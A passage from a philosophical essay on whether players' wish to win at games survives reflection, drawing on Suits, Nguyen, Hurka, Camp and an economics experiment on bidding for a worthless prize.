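In some games, rivalry is part of the prelusory goal. A golfer can achieve hers alone, but in Olympic sprinting, as Hurka describes it, the goal is to cross a line on the track before one's competitors. Both golf and sprinting fit Suits's definition, but his argument gives someone who has a house to build no reason to race people instead.

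She might have a reason if opponents are an especially good source of difficulty. Unlike a mountain, a chess opponent responds to every move. In a 1970 article that Yorke summarizes, Suits describes a businessman, J. B. Lovegold, who realizes that he has been keeping a weaker competitor, N. Croach, in business. Lovegold would make more money without Croach, but he has more fun making it against competition, and he concludes that he has been playing a game for over a year without knowing it. He presumably likes to come out ahead of Croach, but if he drove Croach out of business, he would lose the competition he was giving up profits for.

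The chess player would likewise be sorry if her friend gave up the game. But if she wanted only difficulty from him, a chess program set to the right strength could take his place. Most people in her position would feel that something was missing, perhaps the pleasure of beating a person, or perhaps only his company.

Suits's remarks about competition in utopia don't settle which it would be. He plainly expects people there to win and lose, and to care which they do. In *Return of the Grasshopper* he pictures a time after the end of history when the only events are games won and lost, records set and broken, and the steady accumulation of batting averages. Someone who wants to hold a record alone has an exclusionary desire, because others can take it from her only by doing better. Yet the worst offenders in that book are the spoilsports who refuse to play, rather than people who care too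 much about winning. Suits compares spoilsports to murderers, but cheats only to thieves. Yorke writes that utopians need games partly to vent "their competitive urges", but the phrase is Yorke's, not Suits's. Suits seems to assume that players enjoy victory, but he never uses that enjoyment as a step in his argument.

Suits's cure for psychic disturbances might remove some of the desire to win. Some people want to outrank others because they feel worthless when they don't, and a perfect therapy would presumably relieve them of that. The psychiatrist Eric Berne's book *Games People Play* describes people acting out "games" to keep their psychological balance. Suits objected that these people would have no reason to continue once they were free of such needs, whereas real players would. So a healthy person must be able to want to win a game. That is easy to accept when the game is an evening's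 chess, but it's harder to believe that a healthy person would lose sleep because someone in another town had a higher rating.

Letting people in utopia keep a general desire for rank also creates a logical problem for Suits. The machines can give everyone a yacht, but they can't satisfy two people who each want to be the most admired person in town. Those two would have something to struggle over that neither had chosen as a game, and Suits would be wrong to say that only games are left. To avoid this, he has to suppose either that the cure removes such desires or that people have them only inside games, where they have agreed to do without the machines' help. He settles the matter by how he sets up his utopia, so it can't be evidence that the desire to outrank people in general would survive.

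A very long life would give players some of what they might want from games. Yorke points out that someone who lived forever and won only a quarter of her games would still win infinitely many, so wins would no longer be scarce. But she would be no closer to being better than her opponents, because after a million years she would still be losing three games out of four.

Love of difficulty and the desire to come first often occur in the same person. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman cares less about beauty than about solving hard problems before anyone else does. Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in 2026 and worries about the future of his field. If a machine solves a problem first, he can't, but the problem is still just as hard for anyone who hasn't seen the solution. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician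 at Google DeepMind (not the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen), replies to the medallists' declaration in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He accepts that AI disrupts a system that gives prizes and prestige to the first person to solve a difficult problem, but thinks mathematicians should turn to new questions rather than mourn it.

William Seeker could not have been the first to discover anything, because people in his world already had every truth he could look for, but he went looking anyway. If he had also wanted to compete, he would have needed to find others willing to leave the answers unread.

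## What a player wants: to win, or to struggle

Apart from Suits's triflers, people who play a competitive game try to win, and according to premise 2 they also want to. But people can try hard for something they won't care about an hour later, and C. Thi Nguyen thinks much play is like this. If he is right, many players want to win only while they are playing.

### Two kinds of play

In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), Nguyen separates the goal of a game from a person's purpose in playing it. The goal of charades is to win, but someone who starts a game at a party probably wants people to have fun. If he plays so aggressively that everyone else is miserable, he may win, but he has failed in his purpose.

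*Games and the Art of Agency* (Nguyen, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of play by how a player's purpose relates to the goal. In *achievement play*, a person plays because she values winning, for itself or for what it brings. In *striving play*, she takes on the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle.

Achievement players have to win to get what they want from playing, and striving players don't. A poker professional who wants the money has to win to get it, while someone who runs marathons for his health gets his exercise wherever he finishes. Either kind of player can also want the win or the struggle for itself. A sprinter who simply wants to win is an achievement player like the poker professional, but he wants the win for itself. Someone who enjoys working out chess combinations is a striving player like the marathon runner, but he wants the struggle for itself. One person can also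 play in both ways at once, for instance by playing poker for the money and for fun.

A striving player needs the wish to win only for as long as the game lasts. Nguyen calls this sort of aim a *disposable end*. He describes friends opening a new board game and reading that whoever collects the most green tokens wins. None of them cared about green tokens before. Half an hour later they are working hard on a plan to steal someone else's pile, and at the end of the evening they scoop all the tokens into a plastic bag. By then neither kind of player cares about the tokens, but an achievement player still cares about winning games, while a striving player has let go of the wish to win.

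The wish to win has to be real while it lasts. Nguyen tells of a ten-year-old who enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly so much that, whenever his father was about to go broke, the boy gave him cash so that he could bankrupt him again. Any striving player who kept her purpose in mind would do the same. In a chess game without a clock, she would put off checkmate to prolong the struggle, and then it would no longer be much of a struggle. So she has to forget for a while why she is playing and treat winning as "something very much like a final end". She doesn't forget completely, since she will still stop playing if a fire alarm goes off or a friend in trouble texts her.

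The philosopher Elijah Millgram argues that nobody can acquire a real desire just because it would be useful to have. In his example, a car salesman takes a pill that makes him want moonroofs, so that he can sell them with more enthusiasm. When he loses his job and his employer offers him a discount on a car with all the extras, he won't pay for the moonroof, because he remembers that he wanted one only to help him sell them. Nguyen agrees about the salesman but thinks players are different. The salesman benefits just by having the desire, but a player gets the struggle she wants only by acting on her desire to win, so she has a reason to act on it. That seems right until the game ends. She is then in the salesman's position, because a desire she took up for the sake of the struggle gives her no reason to go on caring who won.

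### Refused lessons and stupid games

Nguyen argues partly from his own case that people do play like this. He took up racquetball with his wife for their health and enjoyment. Suppose they are evenly matched and having exciting games, and a professional offers free lessons to him alone. Nguyen thinks he could reasonably refuse, because the lessons would spoil the games by making them uneven. Someone who played to win ought to accept.

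The example shows that a sensible player need not want to win as often as possible, but it is less clear that he has no lasting wish to win. He might value a win only over someone who could easily have beaten him, and lessons would end such wins. Or he might like winning but care more about his wife's enjoyment. Either way, he would refuse the lessons, and he could still be pleased on Wednesday that he had won on Tuesday.

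If he did take lessons, that wouldn't prove he was an achievement player either. Nguyen points out that games like chess and go become more interesting as people get better at them. So the chess player with her book of openings may be studying to win more or to have better struggles, and an observer could not easily tell which.

Nguyen's other argument is about what he calls stupid games, which are fun only if people try to win and are most fun when they fail. In Twister, players try to keep their balance, but the best part is when they all collapse on top of one another. In another party game, everyone stumbles around with a paper bag on their head, trying to pull off other people's bags. The last person still wearing one has won, and the others try not to laugh while they wait for the winner to notice.

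Twister is better evidence than the racquetball. People who fall over in Twister were really trying to stay up and are delighted to have failed, so a lasting wish to win can't have brought them to the game. This shows that people can take up the aim of winning without caring about the result, but not that they usually do. Twister is also an odd game to generalize from, because few people study for it or go home annoyed that they lost.

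### A wish that comes back every week

Suppose, though, that the two friends are striving players. From one week to the next, each of them wants a good struggle. Both can have one on the same evening, which is why Nguyen thinks such players can turn competition into cooperation. This lasting wish is therefore not positional. Their wish to beat each other is positional, and on any given night exclusionary, but it starts with the first move and is gone by the time they have put the pieces away. If they reflect between games, they will have no wish to win to reflect on.

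When a wish comes and goes, it makes more sense to ask whether a person who had thought it over would let it come back than whether she has it while she is reflecting. Hunger goes away after lunch, but that doesn't show that it fails to survive reflection. The chess player would let her wish to win come back. She knows that next week she will want her friend to lose, and that she could avoid wanting this by staying at home, but she sets up the board anyway.

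The comparison with hunger is imperfect, because a hungry person who gets no food is worse off, while a striving player who loses a good game has still had the struggle she wanted. So she would endorse having the wish to win without thinking it important that she win. This positional desire survives reflection, but reflection gives her no lasting concern with who comes out ahead. Unless players also care about winning once the game is over, premise 2 supports only this weaker form of step 4.

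### What strivers need from winning

Many players seem to have a lasting wish to win. In *How Much Are Games Like Art?*, a review of Nguyen's book, Hurka (2021) thinks even the wish for a good struggle often depends on it, because one thing players want from a struggle is pressure. A five-foot putt on the practice green is a different challenge from the same putt to win the Open Championship, or even a match at the local club. Top golfers relish being in contention late in a major tournament. But Hurka thinks most people can't feel serious pressure unless they have something at stake beyond the game, so the pleasure of holding one's nerve is mostly open to people who care about winning in more than the temporary way Nguyen describes.

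How much this helps premise 2 depends on what is at stake. Hurka mentions cash and careers, and quotes the golfer Lee Trevino's definition of pressure as playing for five dollars with two in your pocket. A golfer in that position has a lasting reason to want to win, but the reason is the money, and he would be just as glad to get it another way. Only someone who feels pressure when nothing but the result is at stake must have a wish to come out ahead. Hurka also allows that a temporary wish could produce pressure, and the people sweating over green tokens suggest that it sometimes does.

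In *Defending Games*, Nguyen replies to Hurka on why struggles are worth having. Hurka's answer is that doing something difficult is an achievement. Nguyen thinks that players often care more about what the struggle is like. Climbing guidebooks usually give a boulder one rating for difficulty and another for quality, which covers how interesting and elegant the movements are. Plenty of easy climbs get the full four stars and plenty of hard ones get none, and climbers who visit a distant area often look for highly starred climbs. One board game critic gave 9.5 out of ten to a very demanding game about railway companies and 3.5 to another from the same family that was about as hard. Nguyen himself has climbed for years without getting much past late novice, although he is far better at intellectual games.

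The question about positional desires doesn't depend much on which of them is right, because a climber can enjoy either a beautiful climb or a difficult one without anyone else having to fail. Hurka's point about pressure is a more serious objection to the idea that strivers care about winning only temporarily, and Nguyen's reply doesn't answer it.

Hurka also doubts that people can be absorbed in a game and stand back to appreciate their own play at the same time. When the basketball player Kawhi Leonard took a last-second shot to win a playoff series, he could focus only on the rim and the defender's outstretched hand. This counts against some of what Nguyen says about the beauty of playing. But people can have disposable ends as long as they care about different things at different times, and Hurka agrees that they do.

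### Whether players keep the wish inside the game

According to Nguyen, a striving player sets up a temporary self that cares only about winning, while her enduring self watches from the background. Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, doubts that people often manage to keep the two this separate. In her experience, even skilled players who are thoroughly engaged keep thinking about the people they are playing with, and this affects which moves appeal to them. When someone becomes completely absorbed in winning, Camp isn't sure whether that person has slipped into achievement play.

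A game can also affect its players afterwards. Camp hates Monopoly partly because she can be ruthless at it and even revel in that, which reveals something about her real character. She thinks a good-hearted person who plays it to placate a whining child could become quicker to notice chances to exploit other people's money troubles.

Nguyen had already granted that some players keep their larger purpose in mind, such as chess tutors who choose moves to teach their pupils something. He thinks this happens in a few special cases, while Camp thinks it is common. Both rely largely on their own experience of playing, so it is hard to say who is closer to the truth. If Camp is, the wish to win is less disposable than Nguyen suggests, and more of it will remain after the game ends.

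Camp also questions whether there is a stable self behind the temporary one. Nguyen compares a person's ways of acting to the tools in a Swiss Army knife, which suggests an owner who picks them up and puts them down. Camp thinks people may be more like chameleons, which change with their setting. On this view, a person exercises her agency as much in choosing which settings to enter as in her considered commitments. If so, the chess player's wish to crush her friend on Tuesday night is as much her own as her hope on Wednesday that he slept well, and it would be a mistake to look for her real wishes only in what she thinks between games. That makes the temporary wish harder to dismiss, but it also makes it less clear whose reflection should settle the matter.

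### Whether anyone really wants to win

Kendall Walton's theory in "It's Only a Game!", which he proposed mainly to explain sports fans, would undermine premise 2 more completely. Fans get extremely worked up during a match, but Walton says many of them forget about it afterwards much sooner than they would if they had cared as deeply as they seemed to. He compares them to Charles, a man in a cinema who shrieks when a green slime on the screen comes straight at him. Charles doesn't run out of the building or call the police, so Walton thinks he isn't really afraid and only makes believe that he is. Likewise, Walton thinks fans have a modest interest in the result and make believe, perhaps without noticing, that it matters far more.

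Philosophers who follow Walton say much the same about players, except those who stand to gain money or fame. If this is true of the chess player, she doesn't strongly wish to win, even in the middle of a game. She has a mild preference for winning and a vivid imagination, so she has very little positional desire to keep or remove on reflection.

Nguyen replies that make-believe aims don't guide what people do the way the aim of winning does. When children pretend tree stumps are bears, they run away from one stump and towards others, because they really want to go on being frightened. If they were acting on the wish to escape, they would leave the forest. A chess player who wants to win, by contrast, plays the moves she thinks will win.

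Camp thinks this argument ends in a stalemate. A follower of Walton can say that the player is pretending to want to win, and that this pretence guides her moves. He can add that if she really wanted to win, she would do things she doesn't do, such as accept free lessons. Both sides agree about how she feels and what she does, and differ only in how to describe it. Camp herself thinks the wish is real, because the feelings people have in games are too mixed up with the rest of their lives to count as pretence.

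Morgan (2026), in *What Fictionalists Get Wrong About the Value of Winning*, denies that most fans are as Walton describes them. Joseph Moore, a philosopher who accepts the make-believe theory, reports that his euphoria at a skier's victory lasted "all of fifteen seconds" before he started thinking about the shuttle bus. Morgan regards such fans as a tiny minority. He cites a 2023 survey in which 47 percent of Americans counted as avid or involved fans and another 26 percent as casual ones, and a Tottenham supporter who describes going over his team's missed chances after a defeat. But following sport keenly doesn't necessarily mean minding about a result for long, and Morgan's evidence for how long fans mind depends a good deal on what they say about themselves.

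Morgan's other evidence is that fans detest match fixing and jeer at players who fake injuries. Another philosopher, Nils-Hennes Stear, points out that nobody complains that Sylvester Stallone wasn't really trying to knock out Dolph Lundgren in a *Rocky* film. Morgan concludes that fans care so much because they believe, correctly, that victory is a real achievement. Their anger shows that they want the players to really try, but it doesn't quite show that their own concern with the result is real, since the players' honest effort might be what allows fans to become absorbed in the pretence.

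Fans would also be a problem for Nguyen's account if it were extended to them. A supporter does none of the struggling, so she can't want her team to win for the sake of her own struggle. She may want the excitement of caring, and a temporary wish for her team to win would be enough for that. But if she is still unhappy three days after a defeat, her wish for them to win is a lasting one.

### Paying to win nothing

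Economists have tried to isolate the wish to win by taking away everything else a winner might get. The best-known attempt comes at the end of the experiment in *Experimental comparison of multi-stage and one-stage contests* (Sheremeta, 2010). Students at Purdue University competed in anonymous groups of four for a prize of 120 "francs", worth two dollars. In each round they received 120 francs and chose how much to bid. A computer then drew the winner, and each student's chance of winning was her bid divided by the total of all four bids. Everyone paid their bid, whether they won or lost.

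If *n* players care only about money and the prize is worth *V*, standard theory predicts that each will bid

b = (n − 1)V / n²,

because at that point nobody can do better by bidding more or less. With four players and a prize of 120, that is 3 × 120 / 16, or 22.5 francs. In fact the students bid 34.1 francs on average, so that a typical group paid about 136 francs between them for a prize of 120.

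After sixty rounds of this and of a two-stage version, the students played one last contest under the same rules for a prize of zero. They knew they would have to pay for their bids and that the winner would only be told they had won. About 58 percent bid nothing, some 30 percent bid up to 30 francs (fifty cents), and another 12 percent bid more. The average bid, including the zeros, was 11.8 francs, or roughly twenty cents.

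Sheremeta used this to estimate what winning was worth in itself. If a player values winning at *w* on top of the prize *V*, the predicted bid becomes 3(*V* + *w*) / 16. When *V* is zero and the average bid is 11.8 francs, *w* is about 62.9 francs, or a little over a dollar. Adding that to the 120-franc prize gives a predicted bid of 3 × 182.9 / 16, or 34.3 francs, almost exactly what the students had bid.

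The match is impressive, but *w* is an average over a minority who paid to win a prize worth nothing and a majority who didn't, so it describes few actual students. Those who bid nothing in that last contest had still bid 31.3 francs on average in the earlier ones, well above the predicted 22.5, so something besides the wish to win must have raised their bids. Still, students who bid more for the worthless prize had generally bid more for the real one too, even after Sheremeta controlled for how well they had understood the instructions.

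Later evidence is mixed. *Endowment Origin, Demographic Effects and Individual Preferences in Contests* again found that people who placed a higher value on winning made higher bids. It also found that overbidding fell by about 11 to 16 percent when people had earned the money they were bidding with, so part of it may come from people being careless with money they were given. And the excess doesn't appear in every kind of contest. In experiments with tournaments that rank people by how much they do, average effort is close to what theory predicts, according to a survey by Sheremeta (2013). If people put a large value on winning itself in every contest, they should put in more effort than predicted there too.

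The students who paid for a prize worth nothing can't have been striving players, at least in that last round, because typing in a number isn't a struggle. They weren't after an achievement either, since the computer chose the winner by lottery. Some may have been bored or wanted to stop someone else from winning, but the simplest explanation is that they liked the idea of being the winner. They might not have liked it the next morning. They had been trying to win for most of a ninety-minute session, and perhaps they still had that aim.

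### When the score outlasts the game

Some people don't let go of a game's disposable end when the game is over. This helps to explain how value capture, in which a simple measure replaces the richer values it stood for, can happen to players. Nguyen thinks that part of the pleasure of games is relief. In ordinary life people have to balance many vague and conflicting values, but in a game they know exactly what they are supposed to be doing. The relief does no harm if players drop the goal when the game ends, but trouble starts when people want the same clarity in the rest of their lives and accept any number that seems to provide it.

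Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) is about the contrast between scores in games, which people enjoy, and scores in schools and workplaces, which often make study and work feel pointless. One difference is that players can stop playing. If charades is making a party miserable, the guests drop it, and winning immediately seems pointless to them. An employee can't drop her performance rating like this, because her manager will keep using it whether or not she cares about it.

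Chess ratings are somewhere in between. A lead in a single game disappears when the players set up the pieces again, but a rating carries over to later games, and other people can look it up. Some of the internet players in Anderson and Green's study seem to have stopped playing because they had reached a new personal best. A pure striving player would have no reason to stop for that reason alone, so if these players were protecting their ratings, they were giving up the struggle for the sake of the score.

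Camp thinks striving players are always at risk of ending up like this, because winning is so attractive, both in itself and in other people's eyes. A player who ends up like this has the wish that premise 2 seemed to imply, a wish to come out ahead that lasts from one game to the next. But she may have acquired it without deciding that her rating mattered more than her chess. If she noticed what had happened, she would have to ask whether beating people was worth caring about once the game was over.

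## Whether victory is valuable in itself

If winning is good in itself, a chess player has a reason to keep caring about it after the game ends. Otherwise, she may still enjoy winning, but reflection will give her no particular reason to keep wanting it. Most philosophers who write about games agree that playing them can be good for its own sake, but they disagree about whether winning adds anything. Those who think it does may mean that it is good to have done something hard, or that it is good to have beaten somebody.

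### Why achievement might be good

In his half of Hurka and Tasioulas' paper, Hurka gives two reasons for thinking that difficult activities are good in themselves. The first draws on how people rank achievements. Building a successful business is a greater achievement than making a single sale, and tying a shoelace is no achievement at all for most people. These cases seem to differ mainly in difficulty, so if achievement is good, difficulty is a large part of what makes it good.

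The other reason comes from the experience machine, a thought experiment in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine stimulates a person's brain so that she seems to be doing whatever she likes, while she is actually doing nothing. Nozick meant it as a counterexample to the view that only pleasure is good. Hurka argues that life on the machine lacks both knowledge and achievement, because people there may think they are curing cancer or climbing Everest when they aren't. He treats the two as sides of a single good, rational connection to reality. When someone knows something, her mind fits the world, and when she achieves something, she has made the world fit her mind.

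In his review of Nguyen's book, Hurka imagines the experience machine giving someone every inner experience of winning a basketball championship, including the beauty of the shots and the sense of playing at the limit of her abilities. He thinks this would be worth far less than really winning the title, because she hasn't met any of the challenges.

That seems right, but it doesn't single out victory. Someone on the machine has neither won anything nor struggled against anyone, and a striving player could refuse the machine just because it lacks the struggle. A better test would keep the game real and fake only the result. Suppose the chess player fights hard for three hours and loses, and a doctor then offers her a pill that will make her remember a win. Most players would probably refuse it, but they might do so because they don't want to be deceived, and on Hurka's view a false belief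 is bad in itself. So the machine gives us some reason to think that real achievement is good, but it doesn't show how much of that good lies in winning.

### Counting what a win is worth

Hurka also has a model for comparing achievements, which he calls artificial but illustrative. Each goal a person achieves other than by luck counts for one unit, plus one more for every other goal she achieved as a means to it.

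Suppose the chess player's final goal is checkmate. Two intermediate goals serve it, such as winning a pawn and exposing the enemy king, and two smaller goals serve each of those. The four lower goals count 1 each, which makes 4. The two middle goals count 3 each, which makes 6. The top goal counts 7, because she achieved six others on the way to it. The total is

4 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 7 = 17.

Seven unconnected goals would be worth only 7 units. The other ten come from how the goals fit together, which Hurka thinks also makes such a plan difficult. It can fail in more places, and the player has to keep track of more things at once. Hurka would also add value for variety and precision. Golf requires variety because the player has to drive the ball a long way, play out of bunkers and putt. It requires precision because the player has to hit a particular part of the green rather than somewhere near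 it.

Suppose her friend plays just as well but loses through bad luck. He still achieves the four lower goals and the two middle ones, so he keeps 10 units. He gets nothing for the top goal, because an unreached goal can't gain value from the steps towards it. In his paper with Tasioulas, Hurka gives the example of Pete Rose, whose team won the 1975 World Series. Hurka says that even if the team's opponents played as well as Rose did, his play was intrinsically better because his team won. On this view victory has value of its own, and it accounts for 7 of the winner's 17 units.

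The proportion depends on how the plan is structured. If two further goals served each of the four lower ones, the winner would have 49 and the loser 34, so the loser would miss out on less than a third. If instead six simple goals all served the final one directly, the winner would have 13 and the loser only 6. The exact fractions are not reliable, but someone who loses a long, intricate game plausibly achieves more than someone who loses a simple one.

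But none of the 7 units is for outranking anybody. One is for reaching the final goal and six are for the goals she reached along the way. A solo climber whose route had the same structure would also get 7. If the chess player won by default because her friend failed to turn up, she might get just 1, since Hurka says a final goal may be worth only that when someone reaches it without complex means. Even in sprinting, where the goal itself is comparative, rank makes no difference to the sum.

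On this model, people even have some reason to prefer climbing. Two climbers who both reach the top have 34 units between them, whereas two players with equally complex plans can't have more than 27, since at least one of them doesn't win. Chess could make up the difference if an opponent made the task more complex than a mountain would, but then a player benefits more from her opponent's resistance than from beating him.

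Oddly, the loser could also have had all 17 units if he had aimed at something else. If his final goal had been to get through the evening without a blunder, and he had managed it but still lost, he would have achieved everything he set out to do. Hurka could reply that such a player is one of Suits's triflers and isn't really playing chess. That may be so, but it means winning is worth 7 units to a player because he made it his goal, and the model gives him no reason to have chosen that goal over an equally hard one that both friends could reach.

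Hurka thinks that loving difficulty is also good, on the general principle that if something is good, then so is loving it for the property that makes it good. If other people's happiness is good, for instance, then so is benevolence, which is the love of their happiness. Similarly, an amateur who accepts the rules of a game because they make it hard loves the game for what makes it worth playing. By this principle, it is better for the chess player to want to beat her friend because it is hard than because it will put him beneath her, since in Hurka's model the difficulty makes the win good and his being beneath her adds nothing to its value.

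### Whether difficulty needs a comparison

All of this assumes that a task can be hard in itself, not just harder for some people than for others. Another of Nozick's examples casts doubt on that. A man in an isolated mountain village can sink 15 jump shots in 150 tries, while everyone else there can sink only one. He and his neighbours think he is very good at it. Then Jerry West, one of professional basketball's great shooters, arrives. The man shoots as well as he did the day before, but he can hardly still think he is very good. Nozick concludes in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that people have no standard for doing something well apart from how others do it or could do it.

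If the same is true of difficulty, the climber's 17 units are positional after all, since her climb would count as hard only because most people can't manage it.

However, how good someone is at an activity is different from how hard the activity is. West's arrival changes what the villagers think of the man's shooting, but it doesn't make the hoop bigger or the movement simpler. Hurka measures difficulty mostly by complexity, so by his measure the shot is as difficult as before. According to Gingerich (2018), in *Freedom and the Value of Games*, the philosopher Gwen Bradford instead measures difficulty by how intense and how long an effort an activity requires. The man's shots still require as much effort from him as they did before West's visit.

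Neither measure entirely removes comparison. Hurka says that tying a shoelace isn't an achievement unless the person has some disability, so difficulty depends on what the person can do. Effort depends on this even more plainly, since a novice on an easy climb may try as hard as an expert on a very hard one. Yet in his review of Nguyen's book, Hurka insists that both climbers would value the expert's climb far more highly. To explain this, he needs a standard other than the novice's own limits. If complexity alone can't provide it, the obvious candidate is what human beings can generally do. Complexity doesn't cover every case. Hurka admits that it leaves out brute strength, and he isn't sure why people admire strength in weightlifters and boxers but don't admire whatever it takes to win a pie-eating contest.

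Comparing oneself with human beings in general is very different from rivalry. If the man in the village learned to shoot like West, he would have done something hard without taking anything away from West. People might stop thinking of it as an achievement only if everyone learned to do it. So a person's wish to do what few others can do is somewhat positional, because her success is worth less to her as other people improve. Someone who wants to carry out a complex and precise plan doesn't have to mind how many others can do the same.

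World records are a good test of whether rank is valuable in itself, because some are for things that seem to have no other worth. Ridge (2021), in *Games and the Good Life*, discusses a man whose fingernails had a combined length of more than 900 centimetres when he cut them. By then he could no longer open his left hand, and he said he was in constant pain. If outranking everyone were good in itself, his record would have been worth something. Ridge grants that some people seem to admire such achievements, but he doesn't think this one was valuable. The man's perseverance was a virtue, but Ridge thinks he would have had that virtue even if he had never had the chance to show it. It is also hard to believe that his life would have gone worse if somebody in another country had grown longer nails without publicizing it.

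### Excellence or the victory itself

The philosopher Robert Simon has a different reason for denying that victory matters in itself. He describes sport as a mutual quest for excellence, in which competitors push each other to perform and improve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who hold this view think that everyone in a contest can benefit, including the losers, and that the goods of victory are mostly external to sport. When a hard-won victory delights an athlete, Simon thinks it does so because it is a sign that she has performed excellently. If he is right, an athlete wants to win much as Fredericks's student might want to ace a test, as confirmation of what she can do.

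Scott Kretchmar, another philosopher of sport, thinks athletes want more than that. Nguyen reports three of his arguments. The first is that athletes want to have won, and to possess the victory afterwards, as well as to strive. The second is that talk of cooperation sounds like something losers make up to console themselves. The third is that sport can have no drama unless winning is really important, because a loser would otherwise have nothing to redeem in the next match.

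The argument about possession plainly describes what many athletes want, but it doesn't address whether that is worth wanting. Pete Rose is a counterexample to the argument about consolation. He was notorious for how much he would do to win, yet near the end of the sixth game of that World Series, while he still thought he had a chance of winning, he told the opposing team's third-base coach that, win or lose, they were in the greatest game ever played. He said much the same to his own manager after his team lost.

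Redemption is a more interesting idea. The friend who loses on Tuesday can try to make up for it the following week, and both friends would probably miss this if neither cared who won. Nguyen replies that a player can care about winning over many seasons of an amateur soccer league because he enjoys the story of loss and redemption. His aim would last for years, but he would still have adopted it for the experience. Redemption doesn't need a rival, either. A climber who turned back below the summit last summer can return this summer and reach it. Her earlier failure must have been real, but she can make up for it without anyone else failing.

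Kretchmar began with a view much closer to Simon's. Torres and López Frías (2024), in *The Philosophical Journey of Scott Kretchmar*, describe the distinction he drew in 1975 between a test and a contest. Someone who runs 1500 metres to see whether she can finish within a certain time is taking a test. If she runs against someone else to see who is faster, she is in a contest. Kretchmar thought a contest also required the runners to be committed to improving each other's performances. Two runners can both pass the test but only one can win the contest, so a runner who says she wants to win may care mainly about the time she will run against a rival. Tests and contests are harder to separate in chess, where the main problem to solve is the opponent.

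Nguyen agrees with Kretchmar that Simon's account doesn't fit the way people play. If a basketball player were playing to develop and display excellence, she ought to choose a difficult lay-up over an easy two-point shot, because the lay-up would show more skill if it went in and teach her more if it didn't. Simon could answer that taking the easy points is itself a competitive excellence. But Nguyen thinks that players on a truly mutual quest for excellence would also want their opponents to excel. They would take turns setting each other problems that were hard but within reach, as people sometimes do in training.

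The objection is stronger against Simon's account of what players think about during a match than against his account of why the match is worth having. Two players might try their hardest to beat each other because they know this brings out the best in both of them, and Nguyen himself thinks that people can pursue one thing inside a game for the sake of another outside it. So he and Simon disagree about whether excellence is the right purpose. Nguyen imagines a safe drug that erases any badminton skill a person has gained in the past month. Someone who plays to become excellent would refuse it, but someone who loves the struggle might take it every month to enjoy the steep early part of the learning curve again. The rules of badminton don't favour either player's purpose, and neither plays mainly to have won.

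### Lucky and undeserved wins

The better player doesn't always win. The philosopher Nicholas Dixon (1999) lists several reasons: referees make mistakes, players cheat or use gamesmanship, luck decides a close match, and sometimes the better side plays badly on the day. Dixon holds that a central purpose of competitive sport is to find out who is better, so a contest that the better side loses has failed in one way.

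In an 1887 baseball game described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reddy Mack of Louisville had just scored when he got in the way of the Brooklyn catcher so that a teammate could score too. The rules then forbade only base runners to interfere with fielders, and Mack had stopped being a base runner when he crossed home plate. The umpire called the teammate out anyway. The philosopher John Russell thinks this was right, because otherwise the game would have turned into a wrestling match. If the run had stood and Louisville had won by it, the win would have been within the rules, but it would not have shown that Louisville was better at baseball.

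If undeserved wins are worth much less than deserved ones, a win isn't valuable simply as an outcome. This favours Simon, who thought of victory as a sign of something else. But in Dixon's account victory is a sign of superiority, which the friends can't share by taking turns. So anyone who cares about results because they show who is better still has a positional desire.

Luck also causes trouble for Hurka, who says that a person achieves a goal only if she had a justified belief that she would reach it. When two equal players meet, each expects to score half a point, and neither has good grounds for believing that she will win. Taken strictly, then, Hurka's condition has the strange result that the close wins players prize most aren't achievements, while routine wins over weak opponents are. Also, if the friend lost only through bad luck, then the chess player won partly through good luck,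 and it isn't clear that she should get the full 7 units for the top goal.

Hurka could weaken the requirement so that the player only needs good reason, at each stage, to think that what she is doing will work, for example that this sacrifice will win the queen. That gives more sensible answers, but it also shifts credit from the result to the moves that led to it.

### Play, freedom and a good challenge

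In the other half of Hurka and Tasioulas' paper, John Tasioulas argues that the main good in playing games is play, not achievement. Ridge cites his examples of a pensioner at her weekly bingo, children playing blind man's buff, and factory workers kicking a ball about in their lunch break. None of these people is achieving much, and people enjoy games of chance partly because they can give themselves up to luck. Tasioulas suspects that philosophers who explain games by achievement have applied the work ethic to play. According to Torres and López Frías, Kretchmar reached a similar view about excellence and listed five other things people seek in sport, including knowledge, aesthetic enjoyment and community.

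Tasioulas's main counterexample to Hurka is a man called Joe who counts blades of grass. Joe tries to count the blades on as many lawns as he can in a year and to remember the number for each. He works by hand for twelve hours a day, fasts every other day, and becomes ten times as good at it as an amateur. This is very difficult, but Tasioulas sees hardly anything valuable in it. He concludes that overcoming difficulty is good only when the activity is worthwhile in some other way, and that games are typically worthwhile because they are play.

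Joe's counting looks better if he does it for fun, for no more than seven days a year. According to Ridge, it looks better still if other people compete with him at an annual festival. Rivals help to make the achievement valuable here by turning a lonely obsession into a game that people share, including whoever finishes last.

Ridge agrees that an achievement needs some other value to make it worth having, but he thinks several kinds of value can do this. It might be the beauty of a chess combination, the exercise, or the fairness of a game won by good moves rather than bluster. Sometimes the value of play helps explain why an achievement is worth having, and sometimes a worthwhile achievement makes the play better.

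Ridge also doubts that players think much about achievement when they decide to play. Someone who said she played chess to get some achievements would sound a little narcissistic. She is more likely to say that chess is an engaging challenge. This matters when she loses, because she has still had the challenge she came for, whereas a wish for achievement would no longer justify having played. Ridge may overstate this. People don't often say that they want achievements in general, but a player can naturally say that she wants to win the county title before she is forty, and she will be disappointed if all she gets is a series of engaging challenges.

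Gingerich adds freedom to the list. Nobody has to play a game, and many games also leave players a wide choice of what to do next. Someone playing Pictionary can draw a word in many ways. A checkers player who always sees the best move has no such choice as long as she is trying to win, so a weaker player may feel freer in the same position. Games also let people see their decisions through. Someone who works to save Venice's canals may never find out whether she has saved them, but a chess player usually learns the same day how her plan turned out, whether she wins or loses. Wanting badly to win can even make players feel less free, since Gingerich thinks that a player who is desperate to find the right move may feel frustrated where a more relaxed one would feel free.

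### Needing an opponent and needing to beat one

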